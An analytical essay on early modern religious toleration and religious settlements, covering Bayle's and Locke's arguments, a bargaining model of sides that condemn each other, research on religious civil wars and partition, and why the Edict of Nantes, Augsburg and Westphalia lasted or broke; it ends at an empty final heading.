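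This answer implies that a man who sincerely believes in persecution must persecute, because people must follow their consciences. Bayle accepted this but denied that it made the persecutor innocent. Solère defends the position as consistent. A good intention does not make a bad act good. People can be innocently mistaken about a mystery like the Trinity, but Bayle thought reason made the basic rules of morality plain to everyone. The sincere persecutor therefore does wrong whether he acts or not, and he is to blame for having got into that position. This makes Bayle's theory coherent, but it will not stop a persecutor who doesn't know the argument. Bayle relied on the law to stop him. A ruler could put down any preacher who meant to seize power by violence, however sincerely the preacher believed that God had sent him.

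Bayle also disputed the claim that heretics poison souls and so deserve worse punishment than ordinary poisoners. He replied that a poisoner knows she is committing a crime and gives her victim no choice, whereas a heretic thinks he is saving his neighbour, gives his reasons, and leaves the neighbour free to refuse them. He added that the ruler can send better preachers as an antidote.

Bayle's argument applies even to a powerful ruler who is certain she is right, because she only has to notice that her rivals are equally certain. If she cares about members of her church in other countries, she has a practical reason not to endorse a rule that foreign rulers will use against them. She loses that reason if no ruler anywhere can match her power, but she still faces the demand that she justify her power by principles the other side also accepts, such as the prohibitions on murder and theft.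 This demand and Williams's argument that government has a limited purpose hold up better against a certain and powerful ruler than the other arguments do. But a ruler who denies that she owes heretics any justification can reject both.

A ruler's belief that a sect is harming others is the hardest to answer. Bayle's answer works for adults who listen to a heretic and could walk away, but much less well for children and others who cannot refuse. A ruler who sees a sect killing its children can appeal to a rule that the sect's neighbours, and probably the sect itself, accept. If she thinks the sect is damning its children, she can appeal only to her own doctrine. Bayle would allow her to use force only in the first case. His distinction gives little guidance when the two sides disagree about who counts as a victim.

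Bayle's exclusions from toleration were narrower than Locke's but still considerable. He had argued in 1682 that a society of atheists could endure, yet in the *Commentary* he did not let atheists appeal to conscience, since they believed in no God who could command them to speak. He was also lenient towards Protestant states that banished converts to Catholicism, and he excused the execution of disguised friars because he presumed they were spies or plotters.

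### Four kinds of toleration

Forst, in *Toleration in Conflict* (2013), describes toleration as containing a dispute without resolving it, and he distinguishes four conceptions of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Toleration* sets out the same four. It classifies the Edict of Nantes and Ottoman rule under the permission conception and the Peace of Augsburg under the coexistence conception. The other settlements and texts can be classified by the same definitions.

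| Conception | What it involves | Settlements | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | An authority lets a minority practise its religion on set terms, and the minority accepts a lower rank | Edict of Nantes, the Ottoman dhimma, England's Toleration Act | Castellio, the politiques |
| Coexistence | Groups of similar strength prefer a truce to a war | Peace of Augsburg, Peace of Westphalia | The politiques, when neither side could win |
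| Respect | People who disagree treat each other as political equals, under rules that all can accept | The Ottoman Reform Edict, on paper | Williams, Locke and Bayle, apart from the people they excluded |
| Esteem | Each side finds real value in the other's beliefs, while still thinking them partly wrong | None | Gotthold Lessing's play *Nathan the Wise* (1779) |

One settlement can involve several of these kinds of toleration at once. Under the Peace of Westphalia, Catholic and Lutheran princes coexisted, but a Catholic weaver who had moved to a Lutheran town after 1624 lived there by permission.

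Respect can also be unequal in practice. A rule that keeps all religion indoors applies to Catholics and Calvinists alike, but it restricts Catholics more because they want to hold processions. Esteem requires far more than most believers could give, since someone who thinks the Mass is idolatry cannot easily admire it. Bodin came closer to esteem than most in his *Colloquium of the Seven*, a conversation between men of different faiths that nobody wins, but he did not publish it.

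### Which came first, the arguments or the settlements?

The most famous arguments for toleration came too late to have produced the German settlements. The princes made peace at Augsburg in 1555 and their successors did so at Westphalia in 1648, but Bayle and Locke published roughly forty years after Westphalia. Castellio wrote early enough to have influenced Augsburg, and he dedicated his book to a Lutheran prince, Duke Christoph of Württemberg. But the 1555 terms protected rulers and excluded Anabaptists, and they could have been reached without his ideas.

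Locke's published *Letter* did not influence even England's Toleration Act. Parliament passed the Act in May 1689, around the time a Dutch printer was bringing out the Latin text, and the English translation appeared that autumn. The Act was also narrower than Locke wanted, since it exempted most Protestant dissenters from penalties but still kept them out of public office.

The politiques and Williams are more likely to have influenced events, because they held power. L'Hôpital helped to write the edict of 1562, and Williams helped to govern Rhode Island, whose royal charter of 1663 protected differences of religious opinion. Elsewhere, exhaustion and a balance of forces seem to have been the main causes of toleration, and the arguments helped people to accept what they had already conceded.

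These arguments also deserve some suspicion because they suited the people who made them. Castellio, Williams, Locke and Bayle all wrote as exiles or as members of a weaker party, and their opponents mostly held office. This does not make the arguments wrong, but people who accept them while weak may drop them after gaining power. Augustine, for example, opposed force until his own side had the emperor's help.

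The arguments probably mattered more later, when people under no military pressure had to decide how far toleration should go. In his 1776 notes on Locke's *Letter*, Thomas Jefferson listed the people Locke would not tolerate and added that where Locke had stopped short, others could go on. The religious freedom statute he drafted for Virginia, which became law in 1786, made no exception for Catholics or atheists.

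## When is a division better than a fight for sides that condemn each other?

Two sides that condemn each other can both do better by dividing resources than by fighting over all of them, because fighting harms both. Condemnation narrows the range of divisions that both will accept. If each side thinks the other's practice must not exist anywhere, there may be no such division.

The standard version of this argument is about states. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates it with two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they cannot agree, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

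Wanting to win is therefore not enough to explain a war. Fearon thought that rational leaders fail to reach such deals mainly because they have private information about their strength or determination and reasons to lie about it, or because they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. He was less convinced by a third explanation, that some things cannot be divided.

In Fearon's model, states do not mind what happens in each other's territory. The model below extends his to sides that condemn each other. Its numbers are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured how much Catholics in 1555 minded Lutheran parishes.

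### Adding condemnation to the bargain

Sides A and B divide resources that total 1, with a share s going to A and 1 − s to B. A would win a fight for everything with probability p. Fighting would reduce A's payoff by c_A, and each unit of resources under B's practice reduces it by d_A. The corresponding losses for B are c_B and d_B.

Under a division, A's total is its own share minus the spillover from B's:

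s − d_A(1 − s)

If A fights and wins, it gets 1. If it loses, B runs everything and A gets −d_A. On average, fighting gives A:

p − d_A(1 − p) − c_A

A accepts a division if the first total is at least as large as the second, which means that s must be at least p − c_A/(1 + d_A). The same steps for B show that s can be at most p + c_B/(1 + d_B). Both sides therefore accept any s in this range:

p − c_A/(1 + d_A) ≤ s ≤ p + c_B/(1 + d_B)

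Suppose the sides are evenly matched, so p is 0.5, and each would lose 0.2 by fighting, whoever won. If neither minds the other's practice, they can agree on any share for A from 0.3 to 0.7, as in the $100 example. If each loses 3 for every unit under the other's practice, the range shrinks to 0.45 to 0.55.

The range shrinks because condemnation raises the stakes. The difference between winning and losing everything is now worth 4 to each side instead of 1, so a cost of 0.2 matters much less. Augustine's comparison of eternal hell with the brief fire of a furnace is an extreme case of such stakes. As d grows without limit, the range narrows toward the single point s = p, but it never disappears as long as both sides agree on their chances.

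Both sides may accept a division they hate because they expect a fight to be worse. With d at 3 and an even split, each side gains 0.5 from its own half and loses 1.5 from the other's, for a total of −1. Each would therefore rather that neither had any resources, but a fight would leave each with −1.2 on average. View A in the galaxy example could likewise prefer a division to a war.

### Disagreeing about who would win

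Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.65, while B still thinks A's chance is 0.5. Without condemnation, A wants a share of at least 0.45 and B will concede up to 0.7, so they can still make a deal. With d at 3, A wants at least 0.6 and B will concede at most 0.55, so they fight.

The sides could disagree about A's chances by as much as 0.4 in the first case and still find a deal, but by only 0.1 in the second. Condemnation of this kind leaves a deal possible, but a much smaller disagreement about A's chances can prevent it.

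Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would agree on each side's odds of winning a war. They disagree when one of them knows something the other does not, such as a battle plan or an ally's intentions, and has reason to hide it or to bluff. Religion can be another source of disagreement, because a side that expects God's help will rate its chances higher, and its opponents will not accept that reason. A long war tends to bring the estimates closer, which may partly explain why so many religious settlements followed one.

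A side can also exaggerate how strongly it condemns the other's practice. If only A condemns B's practice, at a rate of 3 per unit, the smallest share A will accept rises from 0.3 to 0.45. A side that objects less could demand the same share by pretending to object as much. At Augsburg, Ferdinand and the Lutherans both appealed to conscience, and neither could check the other's sincerity.

### When the practice must not exist anywhere

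Some people object to a practice so absolutely that its scale hardly matters. They may find one slave market anywhere intolerable and think a second makes things only slightly worse. In the model, A loses a fixed amount D_A if B's practice exists anywhere, and B loses D_B if A's does.

A's total under any division is now s − D_A. A fight gives it p − (1 − p)·D_A − c_A on average, because it suffers the loss only if B wins. A therefore needs a share of at least p + p·D_A − c_A, and B will concede at most p − (1 − p)·D_B + c_B. A deal exists only if:

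p·D_A + (1 − p)·D_B ≤ c_A + c_B

The table compares the two kinds of objection. A fight takes 0.2 from each side, both sides have the same objection, and B always puts A's chance of winning at 0.5.

| Each side's loss from the other's practice | A's estimate of its chance | Smallest share A accepts | Largest share B concedes | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
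| None | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 3 per unit | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 3 per unit | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | No |
| Fixed loss of 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Fixed loss of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | No |

A fixed loss of 0.5 rules out a deal even though both sides agree on the odds, while a loss of 3 per unit does not. A division keeps both practices going, so both sides are certain to suffer the full fixed loss. A war ends one of the practices, so only the loser suffers it. A division is therefore better than a war only if the fighting would do more harm than the extra condemnation.

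Concessions also fail to placate A if its objection is absolute. A gains land with each parish that B hands over, but it is just as offended until B's last temple closes. If A's objection is proportional, each parish handed over makes A feel a little better about the rest.

An absolute objection matters less when a weak side holds it. If only A objects, with a fixed loss of 1, the condition for a deal becomes p ≤ 0.4. A sect with little chance of winning will therefore accept a division, but may refuse the same terms once it is nearly as strong as its neighbours.

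### What the sides can offer each other

The model includes only the losses a side would fight to prevent, and these can be much smaller than the wrong that side sees. A territorial division could therefore satisfy Theodore Beza, who thought a ruler's duty to suppress the Mass ended at the border, but not a Catholic who felt bound to recover every baptised soul.

One side can also give up the practice that the other finds intolerable. Suppose again that only A objects, with a fixed loss of 1, and that the sides are evenly matched. Without a ban, A needs a share of at least 0.8 and B will concede only 0.7. If B offers to ban the practice, which would reduce the value of B's share by a tenth, A would accept any share, since a fight gives it −0.2 on average, and B would concede up to about two thirds of the resources. A floor rule can thus make a deal possible where redrawing the border cannot,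 provided A can trust B to keep the ban.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) suggests that people who want to prevent suffering could give other groups stars and planets in return for using computing methods that cause no suffering, even if these were somewhat more expensive. But he notes that offering people money to violate a sacred value can make them less willing to compromise. They seem more willing to give up one sacred value in return for another, so the two sides might have to exchange a ban on one's worst practice for a ban on the other's.

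In Tomasik's main example, two groups race to control the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild nature as it is, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in it. With even odds, each can expect 50 out of 100 from the race. He suggests they could instead agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as many insects. Each group might then get about 60 for certain.

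These gains arise because each group can give up what it values less, much as the pope gave up monastery land to recover England, so they do not depend on fighting causing heavy losses. Tomasik recognises that this will not always work. If one group wants only paperclips and the other only staples, and neither minds risk, the paperclip group values a guaranteed two thirds of the universe no more than a two-thirds chance of all of it. Believers who each want only their own god worshipped are in much the same position, and only the losses from fighting give them a reason to settle.

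Tomasik also describes agents who would rather gamble than compromise because each extra unit of resources is worth more to them than the one before. If value grows with the square of resources, half the universe is worth a quarter as much as all of it, so an even chance of winning everything is worth twice as much as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. But people with absolute objections behave similarly, because getting rid of the last temple matters more to them than getting rid of all the others. Many people in early modern Europe talked this way.

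Tomasik expects any compromise to reflect each side's chance of winning. In one of his examples, the ecologists have an 80 percent chance and the welfarists 20 percent. A standard bargaining rule, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting, gives them about 88 and 34, so both do better than they would by fighting, but the stronger side still gets far more. Tomasik says that such bargains are "necessarily weighted by power" and sees no way to avoid this. Relative power helps to predict what sides will accept, but it does not make the result fair. Groups that could not fight, like the Anabaptists in 1648, had little to bargain with.

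Even absolute objections leave one peaceful option, drawing lots for everything. If A's chance of winning the lottery matched its chance of winning a war, both sides would do better than by fighting, because neither would suffer the losses of war. Fearon mentions that Mafia families apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. He also considers taking turns, though he thinks alternating kings would not have worked in the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War. Catholics and Protestants did take turns holding the bishopric of Osnabrück.

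The problem with a lottery is that the losers would have to give up their religion while they still had an army. Powell (2006) argues that when indivisible stakes appear to cause a war, the actual cause is a commitment problem, meaning the sides cannot bind themselves to a deal both would prefer to fighting.

### Do religious demands make modern wars harder to settle?

The model implies that the sides' demands should matter more than their religions. Catholics and Protestants fighting over who governs a province may care little about each other's worship.

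Svensson's *Fighting with Faith* (2007) found that a government and a rebel group were significantly less likely to end their civil war through a negotiated settlement if either had made explicit religious demands. Whether the two sides came from different religious traditions made no difference. The study covered every such pair in the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's records for 1989 to 2003. Svensson's explanation is that people who base their demands on religion come to see the issues as indivisible.

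Toft (2021), in *Getting Religion Right in Civil Wars*, reports a similar pattern across several studies, in which religion matters as an issue but generally not as an identity. Mediation may be an exception. According to E-International Relations, Russell Leng and Patrick Regan compared more than 700 mediation attempts between 1945 and 1995 and found that religious differences significantly hindered the mediators. But they studied disputes between states, and a mediator can fail even when an acceptable deal exists.

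Deitch's *Is Religion a Barrier to Peace?* (2022) gives weaker support to the idea that religion prevents settlements. In 118 domestic conflicts between 1990 and 2014, religious ones tended to last longer, but religion had no strong, significant effect on how conflicts ended, how violent they were or whether they started again. If the sides had a narrower range of possible deals, their wars would be expected to last longer. The finding on endings counts against Svensson's result, though the studies used different data and 118 conflicts may be too few to reveal a modest effect.

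It is also hard to say which wars are religious. Toft classified 41 civil wars as centrally religious, but her own notes describe religion's role in 19 of them as ambiguous or disputed, as Bormann, Cederman and Vogt (2024) point out in *Getting Religion Wrong*. In Iraq in 2003, for instance, the early insurgents included supporters of the fallen government, nationalists and tribal groups as well as Islamists. *Getting Religion Wrong* is mainly about why wars start, but the same problem affects any count of how they end.

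Religious demands might also accompany failed talks without causing them to fail. A rebel group may adopt them to attract foreign fighters, and a government may refuse to negotiate with a group it has listed as terrorist. *Resolving Jihadists Conflicts?*, the final report of a project funded by the Swedish foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, found that conflicts involving Islamist demands are less likely to end than others and more likely to restart. But it attributes this more to foreign networks and governments' counter-terrorism policies than to anything special about the conflicts. *Negotiating Peace with Islamists?*, a review of 57 studies, likewise found that researchers blame both the Islamists' ideology and governments that overlooked negotiable grievances.

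Some of these wars end in agreements. *What We Know* (Nilsson and Svensson 2018) cites the settlements with the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines and the Islamic Renaissance Party in Tajikistan. The Swedish project counted fourteen armed Islamist groups that had founded political parties as part of a move to peaceful politics. These cases show that religious demands do not always prevent a deal, but they are weak evidence of how often such demands do. The question has become more pressing as the share of government-rebel pairs fighting over a religious claim rose from 3 percent in 1975 to 55 percent in 2015, partly because other kinds of conflict declined.

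### Places that nobody will divide

Ron Hassner, a political scientist, argues that sacred places are especially likely to cause conflict because they cannot be divided. UCTV's *Sharing Jerusalem's Holy Places* (2012) presents a talk based on his book *War on Sacred Grounds*. In his account, believers see a holy site as an irreplaceable whole with fixed boundaries. Half of it is worth less than half as much to them, and a larger site elsewhere would not make up for losing it.

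Ayodhya in northern India fits this description well. A Hindu crowd destroyed a sixteenth-century mosque there in 1992, believing it stood on the birthplace of the god Rama. In 2010 a court ordered the site divided among two Hindu parties and a Muslim one. All three appealed, and in 2019 the Supreme Court awarded the whole site to the Hindus and gave the Muslims land elsewhere.

But people have divided some sacred places. Catholics and Reformed Protestants in Heidelberg shared a church divided by a wall, and the two congregations at Vaals took turns in theirs. Those cases were easier than Rama's birthplace, because Christians can consecrate another church, while a birthplace cannot be moved. A harder case is the Tomb of the Patriarchs in Hebron, which Jews and Muslims both regard as Abraham's burial place. Israel divided it after a Jewish settler murdered 29 Muslims there in 1994, and each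 community has the entire building to itself on ten days a year. The division has lasted, but soldiers guard the building.

Hassner thinks religious leaders can help because they can influence what a site means to believers. After Israel captured Jerusalem's Temple Mount in 1967, leading rabbis told Jews not to enter it, since they might tread on the holiest part of the ancient Temple while ritually impure. Jews could follow this ruling without thinking the place any less holy, because its holiness was the reason to stay out. The ruling helped the government leave the site under Muslim administration.

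*Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* takes a more optimistic view than Hassner does, drawing on research into how the mind comes to treat land as sacred. If people can make a place indivisible, they may be able to make it divisible again. This possibility does not help much in a negotiation next month, because each side has to deal with what its people believe now.

### Does separating people keep the peace?

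A division of territory must also deal with people who live on the wrong side of the line. The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann argued in *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars* (1996) that once an ethnic war has hardened identities, mixed populations cannot live together safely, because each community fears its neighbours and has a reason to strike first. He wanted outside powers to help separate the groups into defensible territories, moving people if necessary.

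By one count, 27 ethnic civil wars had ended since 1944, only eight of them in an agreement that kept the country whole. Such agreements were therefore uncommon, but the count doesn't show that partition would have done better.

Kaufmann was more concerned with fear than with condemnation, but the model can include his argument. If separate territories are harder to attack, each side expects to lose more by fighting, so the range of divisions both would accept widens. Separation does not satisfy people who object to what their former neighbours do even after those neighbours have moved away.

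In a 2000 study of about 125 civil wars, roughly twenty of which had led to partition, Nicholas Sambanis found that partition did not significantly reduce the risk of another war. Carter Johnson replied in 2008 that many of those partitions had left large minorities behind. Where partition had separated the groups almost completely, he found no new war for at least five years, though he had only a handful of such cases. Sambanis and Jonah Schulhofer-Wohl answered in 2009 that results like this depended heavily on which cases a researcher counted as partitions.

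All of these comparisons may understate how well partition works, because countries usually divide after especially bitter wars. But counting only later wars can also overstate it, because that leaves out what people suffer during the separation itself. The partition of India in 1947 drove perhaps 15 million people across the new borders, and estimates of the dead run from about 200,000 to two million. The 1624 rule of the Peace of Westphalia spared most Germans from having to move. A division that requires mass expulsion can easily do as much harm as the fight it was meant to avoid.

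## Why did some settlements last and others break?

The Peace of Westphalia lasted 158 years, the Edict of Nantes 87 and the Peace of Augsburg 63. The difference is partly due to who could change or interpret the rules. No ruler could do either alone under the Peace of Westphalia, whereas the king of France could do both under the Edict of Nantes. But England's Toleration Act and Ottoman toleration of Christians also lasted, even though Parliament and the sultan could have ended them.

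### The Edict of Nantes

Henri IV of France had led the Protestants in the civil wars before he became a Catholic in 1593 to secure his throne. He had to satisfy his old allies, who were well under a tenth of the population but had an army, without alarming Catholics who doubted his conversion.

Musée protestant's *The Edict of Nantes (1598)* describes the four documents that made up Henry IV's settlement. The edict had 92 articles. A second document added 56 "secret" articles, mostly about particular places, and two royal warrants granted the Protestants money and fortresses.

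Protestants gained freedom of conscience, access to public office, and courts with judges of both confessions. They could worship publicly in towns where they had already done so by August 1597 and in some others, but not in Paris or within five leagues of it. Catholics got the Mass back everywhere, and Protestants had to pay tithes to Catholic priests. Great nobles at court could hold Protestant services in their lodgings if they shut the doors and did not sing psalms loudly.

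Henri called the *Édit de Nantes* "perpetual and irrevocable". He also wrote in it that God had not yet allowed all his subjects to worship in one form, so he still hoped for reunion, as the princes at Augsburg had.

One warrant gave the Protestants 45,000 écus a year for purposes the king did not want to name, chiefly their pastors' wages. The other let them keep the fortified towns they held, but only for eight years, and provided 180,000 écus a year for the garrisons. They had about 150 places of refuge, 51 of them garrisoned.

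The Protestants held these fortresses on weaker terms than their right to worship. History of War's *Edict of Nantes, 13 April 1598* explains that the articles had been registered by the parlements, the high courts that registered new laws, so the king could repeal them only through those courts. He could withdraw the warrants for the fortresses whenever he liked. The second warrant records that the Protestants had agreed not to press him for a more formal document and trusted his word.

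The crown renewed the warrant in 1606 and 1611. The fortresses spared the Protestants from relying only on the king's goodwill, but also made them look like a state within the state, which gave every king a reason to attack. Louis XIII fought the Protestants through most of the 1620s and starved La Rochelle, their strongest port, into surrender in 1628 after English fleets failed to relieve it. The Peace of Alès in 1629 let them keep their worship but took away their fortresses.

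Louis XIV began to dismantle the rest after he took personal control of the government in 1661. His officials treated anything the edict did not expressly permit as forbidden. They made congregations prove that they had worshipped in the same place by 1597, and demolished many churches whose members lacked the papers. France had a baseline date much like the German one of 1624, but the king's council decided which congregations qualified. The crown abolished the last mixed courts in 1679. From 1681 it lodged soldiers with Protestant families, who could usually get rid of them only by converting.

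In October 1685 Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes with another registered edict, on the grounds that most Protestants had become Catholics and no longer needed it. He banned Protestant worship and gave pastors fifteen days to leave. He forbade ordinary Protestants to leave, and men caught trying were sent to the galleys. Historians now usually estimate that 150,000 to 200,000 escaped over the following decades, out of perhaps 750,000 or 800,000. Older estimates run to twice as many or more. Most of those who escaped went to the Dutch Republic, England and the German states. The majority of Protestants stayed and conformed, at least in public. In 1787 Louis XVI gave their descendants a legal way to marry and register births.

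### Comparing the settlements

The table compares five settlements. Most of its entries simplify arrangements that changed over time.

| | Augsburg, 1555 | Nantes, 1598 | Westphalia, 1648 | Toleration Act, 1689 | Ottoman dhimma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | Roughly even | Catholics stronger, overwhelmingly so after 1629 | Roughly even | Anglicans much stronger | Muslim rulers much stronger |
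| Fixed baseline | 1552, for some church property | August 1597, for many places of worship | 1624, for worship and property | None | Existing churches, by custom |
| Trusted court | Until about 1600 | Mixed courts, until 1679 | Partly | Ordinary courts | Muslim judges, who restricted Christian testimony |
| Outside guarantor | None | None | France and Sweden | None | None at first, European powers later |
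| Exit | Could leave with property | Louis XIV forbade it | Could leave with property | Could emigrate | Could escape low rank by converting |
| Protection from majority votes | No | No, the king decided | Yes | No | No, the sultan decided |
| Duration | 63 years | 87 years | 158 years | Parliament widened it | Several centuries, until 1856 |

Westphalia had the most safeguards and outlasted the two other treaties between Catholics and Protestants. But the Ottoman arrangement and the Toleration Act lasted even longer with almost none. Safeguards seem to matter most when both sides are strong enough to fight over the rules. When one side is far stronger, a settlement lasts as long as that side finds it useful or right. Henri IV found the Edict of Nantes useful, but his grandson Louis XIV saw no use for it and revoked it.

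Luck also helped some settlements last. In 1714 the British Parliament voted to close the dissenters' schools in England, but Queen Anne died on the day the law was due to take effect. Her successor favoured the dissenters, and Parliament repealed the law a few years later.

A long life doesn't make a settlement good, either. The Ottoman arrangement lasted partly because it gave Christians so little power to object.

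### Can a truce outlast the balance that produced it?

John Rawls used the religious wars to explain why truces are fragile. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he noted that sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants both thought rulers had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy. They might accept toleration as a modus vivendi while neither side could win, but whichever became dominant would drop it.

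Rawls contrasted this with an *overlapping consensus*, in which each group supports the same rules for moral reasons of its own. A Baptist might support freedom of worship because she thinks God wants only willing believers, and an atheist because he thinks people should run their own lives. Neither would stop supporting it if their group became a large majority, whereas a group that was only keeping a truce might.

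Rawls suggested that people might develop such a consensus over time, rather than begin with it. A group might accept liberal rules reluctantly, see them work, and come to value them. Most people's religious beliefs leave some political questions open, so people can often come to value the rules without noticing a conflict with their faith. If they later notice one, they may adjust their doctrine and keep the rules.

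The British philosopher John Gray thought modus vivendi was the better aim. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he argued that there are many good ways to live and that reason cannot always rank them. People who disagree about the good life will also disagree about justice, so he doubted that Rawls's consensus was available. In his view, peace needs only common institutions that rival groups have reason to keep, even if their reasons differ. He still ruled out regimes that practise genocide, torture or religious persecution.

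The Edict of Nantes fits Rawls's account only in part, because the revocation required a king who wanted it as well as a shift in power. The Catholic crown did grow stronger and then break its promise, but Louis XIV revoked the edict 56 years after the Protestants lost their last fortresses in 1629. Cardinal Richelieu, the minister who took La Rochelle, could have gone much further. Koyama (2021), in *The Institutional Foundations of Religious Freedom*, quotes a biographer who says that Richelieu hated the Protestants as heretics but was willing to leave them in peace while they stayed loyal. Richelieu was also soon paying Protestant Sweden to fight the emperor, and persecution at home would have embarrassed him. By 1685 Louis was at peace and had less need of Protestant allies.

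Westphalia fits Gray's view better. Few of the princes who signed it thought the other side had a moral right to its worship. Yet the princes kept the peace even after Sweden lost its empire, Prussia became a great power, and Saxony's ruler converted to Catholicism. Many had come to share interests across confessional lines, such as fear of France or of the emperor.

A follower of Rawls could reply that neither confession ever became strong enough to dictate to the other, so the princes never faced Rawls's test. Germans also came to respect the rule of 1624 more in the eighteenth century, much as Rawls's account of reluctant converts would predict. Both points are fair, but we can't tell from either case whether an overlapping consensus would have held, because neither settlement started from one.

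### Do settlements need an outside enforcer?

Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. She counted a settlement as successful if it lasted five years. She called an outside guarantee "weak" if a foreign leader publicly promised to intervene should the treaty break down, "moderate" if it required at least 500 soldiers, and "strong" if it required at least 10,000.

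In Walter's data, all six civil wars with a guarantee ended in a successful settlement, compared with two of the 35 without one. The gap is partly misleading, because in 24 of those 35 wars the sides never held formal talks, so there was nothing to guarantee. Excluding those 24, settlements succeeded in two of the eleven wars without a guarantee. The difference is still large, but it depends on very few wars. Walter also counts Lebanon in 1976 as a success, although most historians date the end of that civil war to 1990.

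Her explanation is that the sides in a civil war must disarm to form one country. Once a rebel army has handed in its weapons, it can neither enforce the treaty nor survive if the government breaks it, so even rebels who like the terms may fight on. States that make peace with each other can keep their armies. In the same period, 55 percent of wars between states ended in negotiation, compared with 20 percent of civil wars.

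The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, support this account because the sides had no organised armies of their own to disband. Colombia's two parties also split government posts equally and took turns at the presidency, an arrangement similar to Augsburg's.

Walter's later book *Committing to Peace* covers civil wars from 1940 to 1992. The parties signed an agreement in 62 percent of negotiations, but they never carried out almost half of those agreements. She found that successful settlements generally needed both guaranteed shares of power and outside protection, and that settlements with weaker protection tended to have stronger power-sharing.

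Foreign powers may offer guarantees mainly where peace is likely anyway. Walter looked for signs of this and found few, though nobody can fully rule it out without assigning peacekeepers at random. Promises alone may also help less than her first results suggest. *External intervention in civil wars* (2022), a thesis at King's College London, finds them less effective than troops with orders to intervene. That finding fits what happened to the Silesian Lutherans, who had an army nearby, and to the Armenians, who had only promises.

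Walter's argument also explains why the fortresses mattered to French Protestants. Keeping them let Protestants avoid the dangerous step of disarming, and once the fortresses were lost, Protestants had no foreign protector to rely on instead. The German princes never had to disarm, so Westphalia was closer to a peace between states than to the end of a civil war. France and Sweden may therefore get too much credit for the settlement's survival.

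### A common enemy

Outsiders can also keep a peace by threatening both sides. Emperor Charles V and his brother Ferdinand needed German soldiers and money to fight the Ottomans, and Protestant princes learned to ask for religious concessions in return. When the Ottomans besieged Vienna in 1529, the Protestants helped without getting their terms first. After that, they got their terms before helping.

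Iyigun (2006), in *Ottoman Conquests and European Ecclesiastical Pluralism*, used a catalogue of conflicts that killed at least 32 people to test whether Ottoman campaigns in Europe predicted fewer conflicts between Catholics and Protestants. In yearly data for 1450 to 1700, he reports that a campaign cut the likelihood of such a conflict the following year by more than 90 percent. When he averaged the data over five-year periods, the effect was weaker and took longer to appear.

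The 90 percent figure is probably too high. In the same draft, Iyigun reads a coefficient of −0.386 for European wars in general as a fall of roughly 60 percent. In that kind of regression, the coefficient multiplies the expected number of wars by e^(−0.386), or about 0.68, which is a fall of 32 percent. His data also begin almost seventy years before the Reformation, when there were no Protestants to fight, so Ottoman campaigns in those years could make the link look stronger than it was.

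The published version, *Luther and Suleyman* (2008), gives smaller figures. Ottoman conquests reduced the number of new conflicts among Europeans by roughly 25 percent around the start of the sixteenth century, and Iyigun still finds less fighting between Catholics and Protestants when the Ottomans were active. Cause is harder to establish because the sultans chose when to attack. Iyigun argues that they would have preferred to attack while Christians were fighting each other, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

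The timing of the Ottoman threat fits Augsburg fairly well. The emperor made peace with the Ottomans in 1606, and the Diet collapsed in 1608. But the emperor was also at peace with them in 1648, so the threat can't explain why the princes agreed at Westphalia.

### Rulers who no longer needed the church

The economic historians Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama explain the difference by how rulers governed. Weak medieval rulers could not tax or police everyone directly, so they relied on the church to make their rule look legitimate. They also used what Johnson and Koyama call *identity rules*, laws that treat people differently according to their group. *Toleration, Persecution, and State Capacity*, the opening chapter of their book, describes Frankfurt, where Jews had their own laws and leaders but had to live on one street twelve feet wide. A ruler could tolerate such a group while it was useful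 and turn against it in a crisis.

The Reformation damaged the partnership between rulers and the church, and expensive wars forced governments to build better tax systems and courts. Governments found it easier to apply the same rules to everybody, and they had less to gain from enforcing one faith. For example, in 1782 Emperor Joseph II abolished the special clothing and body tax imposed on Jews, but he also sent Jewish children to secular schools and later cut back the rabbis' courts.

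Much of Johnson and Koyama's statistical evidence concerns the persecution of Jews. To test whether hardship led to persecution, they used estimates of past temperatures, since cold weather ruined harvests but did not depend on local politics. They estimate that a persecution would have been 50 percent less likely without a fall in temperature. This is good evidence that toleration under weak rulers was precarious. We can infer little from it about treaties between Catholics and Protestants, because both sides had armies.

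The revocation of the Edict of Nantes is difficult for Koyama and Johnson's theory, because Louis XIV had one of the strongest governments in Europe and used it to end a toleration that weaker kings had kept. In *The Trouble in Getting to Denmark*, they treat the revocation as a failed attempt to restore the old partnership between church and state. They also say that religious violence was worst in relatively strong states such as France and England, while weak Poland saw little. On their account, stronger government first made persecution worse and only later made it unnecessary. That may be true, but it is hard to test, because it is consistent with almost any date for the change.

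The economist James Robinson raised two more objections in a response published with Koyama and Johnson's essay. A ruler who no longer needs the church can allow toleration, but Robinson saw no clear reason why she would want to. He also pointed out that Britain built its modern state while barring Catholics from office, under laws that lasted until the 1820s. Cato Unbound's *Realizing Religious Liberty* (2019), another response, suggests that competition among princes, cities and churches drove the change. Rulers who wanted skilled refugees had a reason to tolerate them. Brandenburg, for example, invited the French Protestants within weeks of the Revocation.

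### Too many explanations for too few cases

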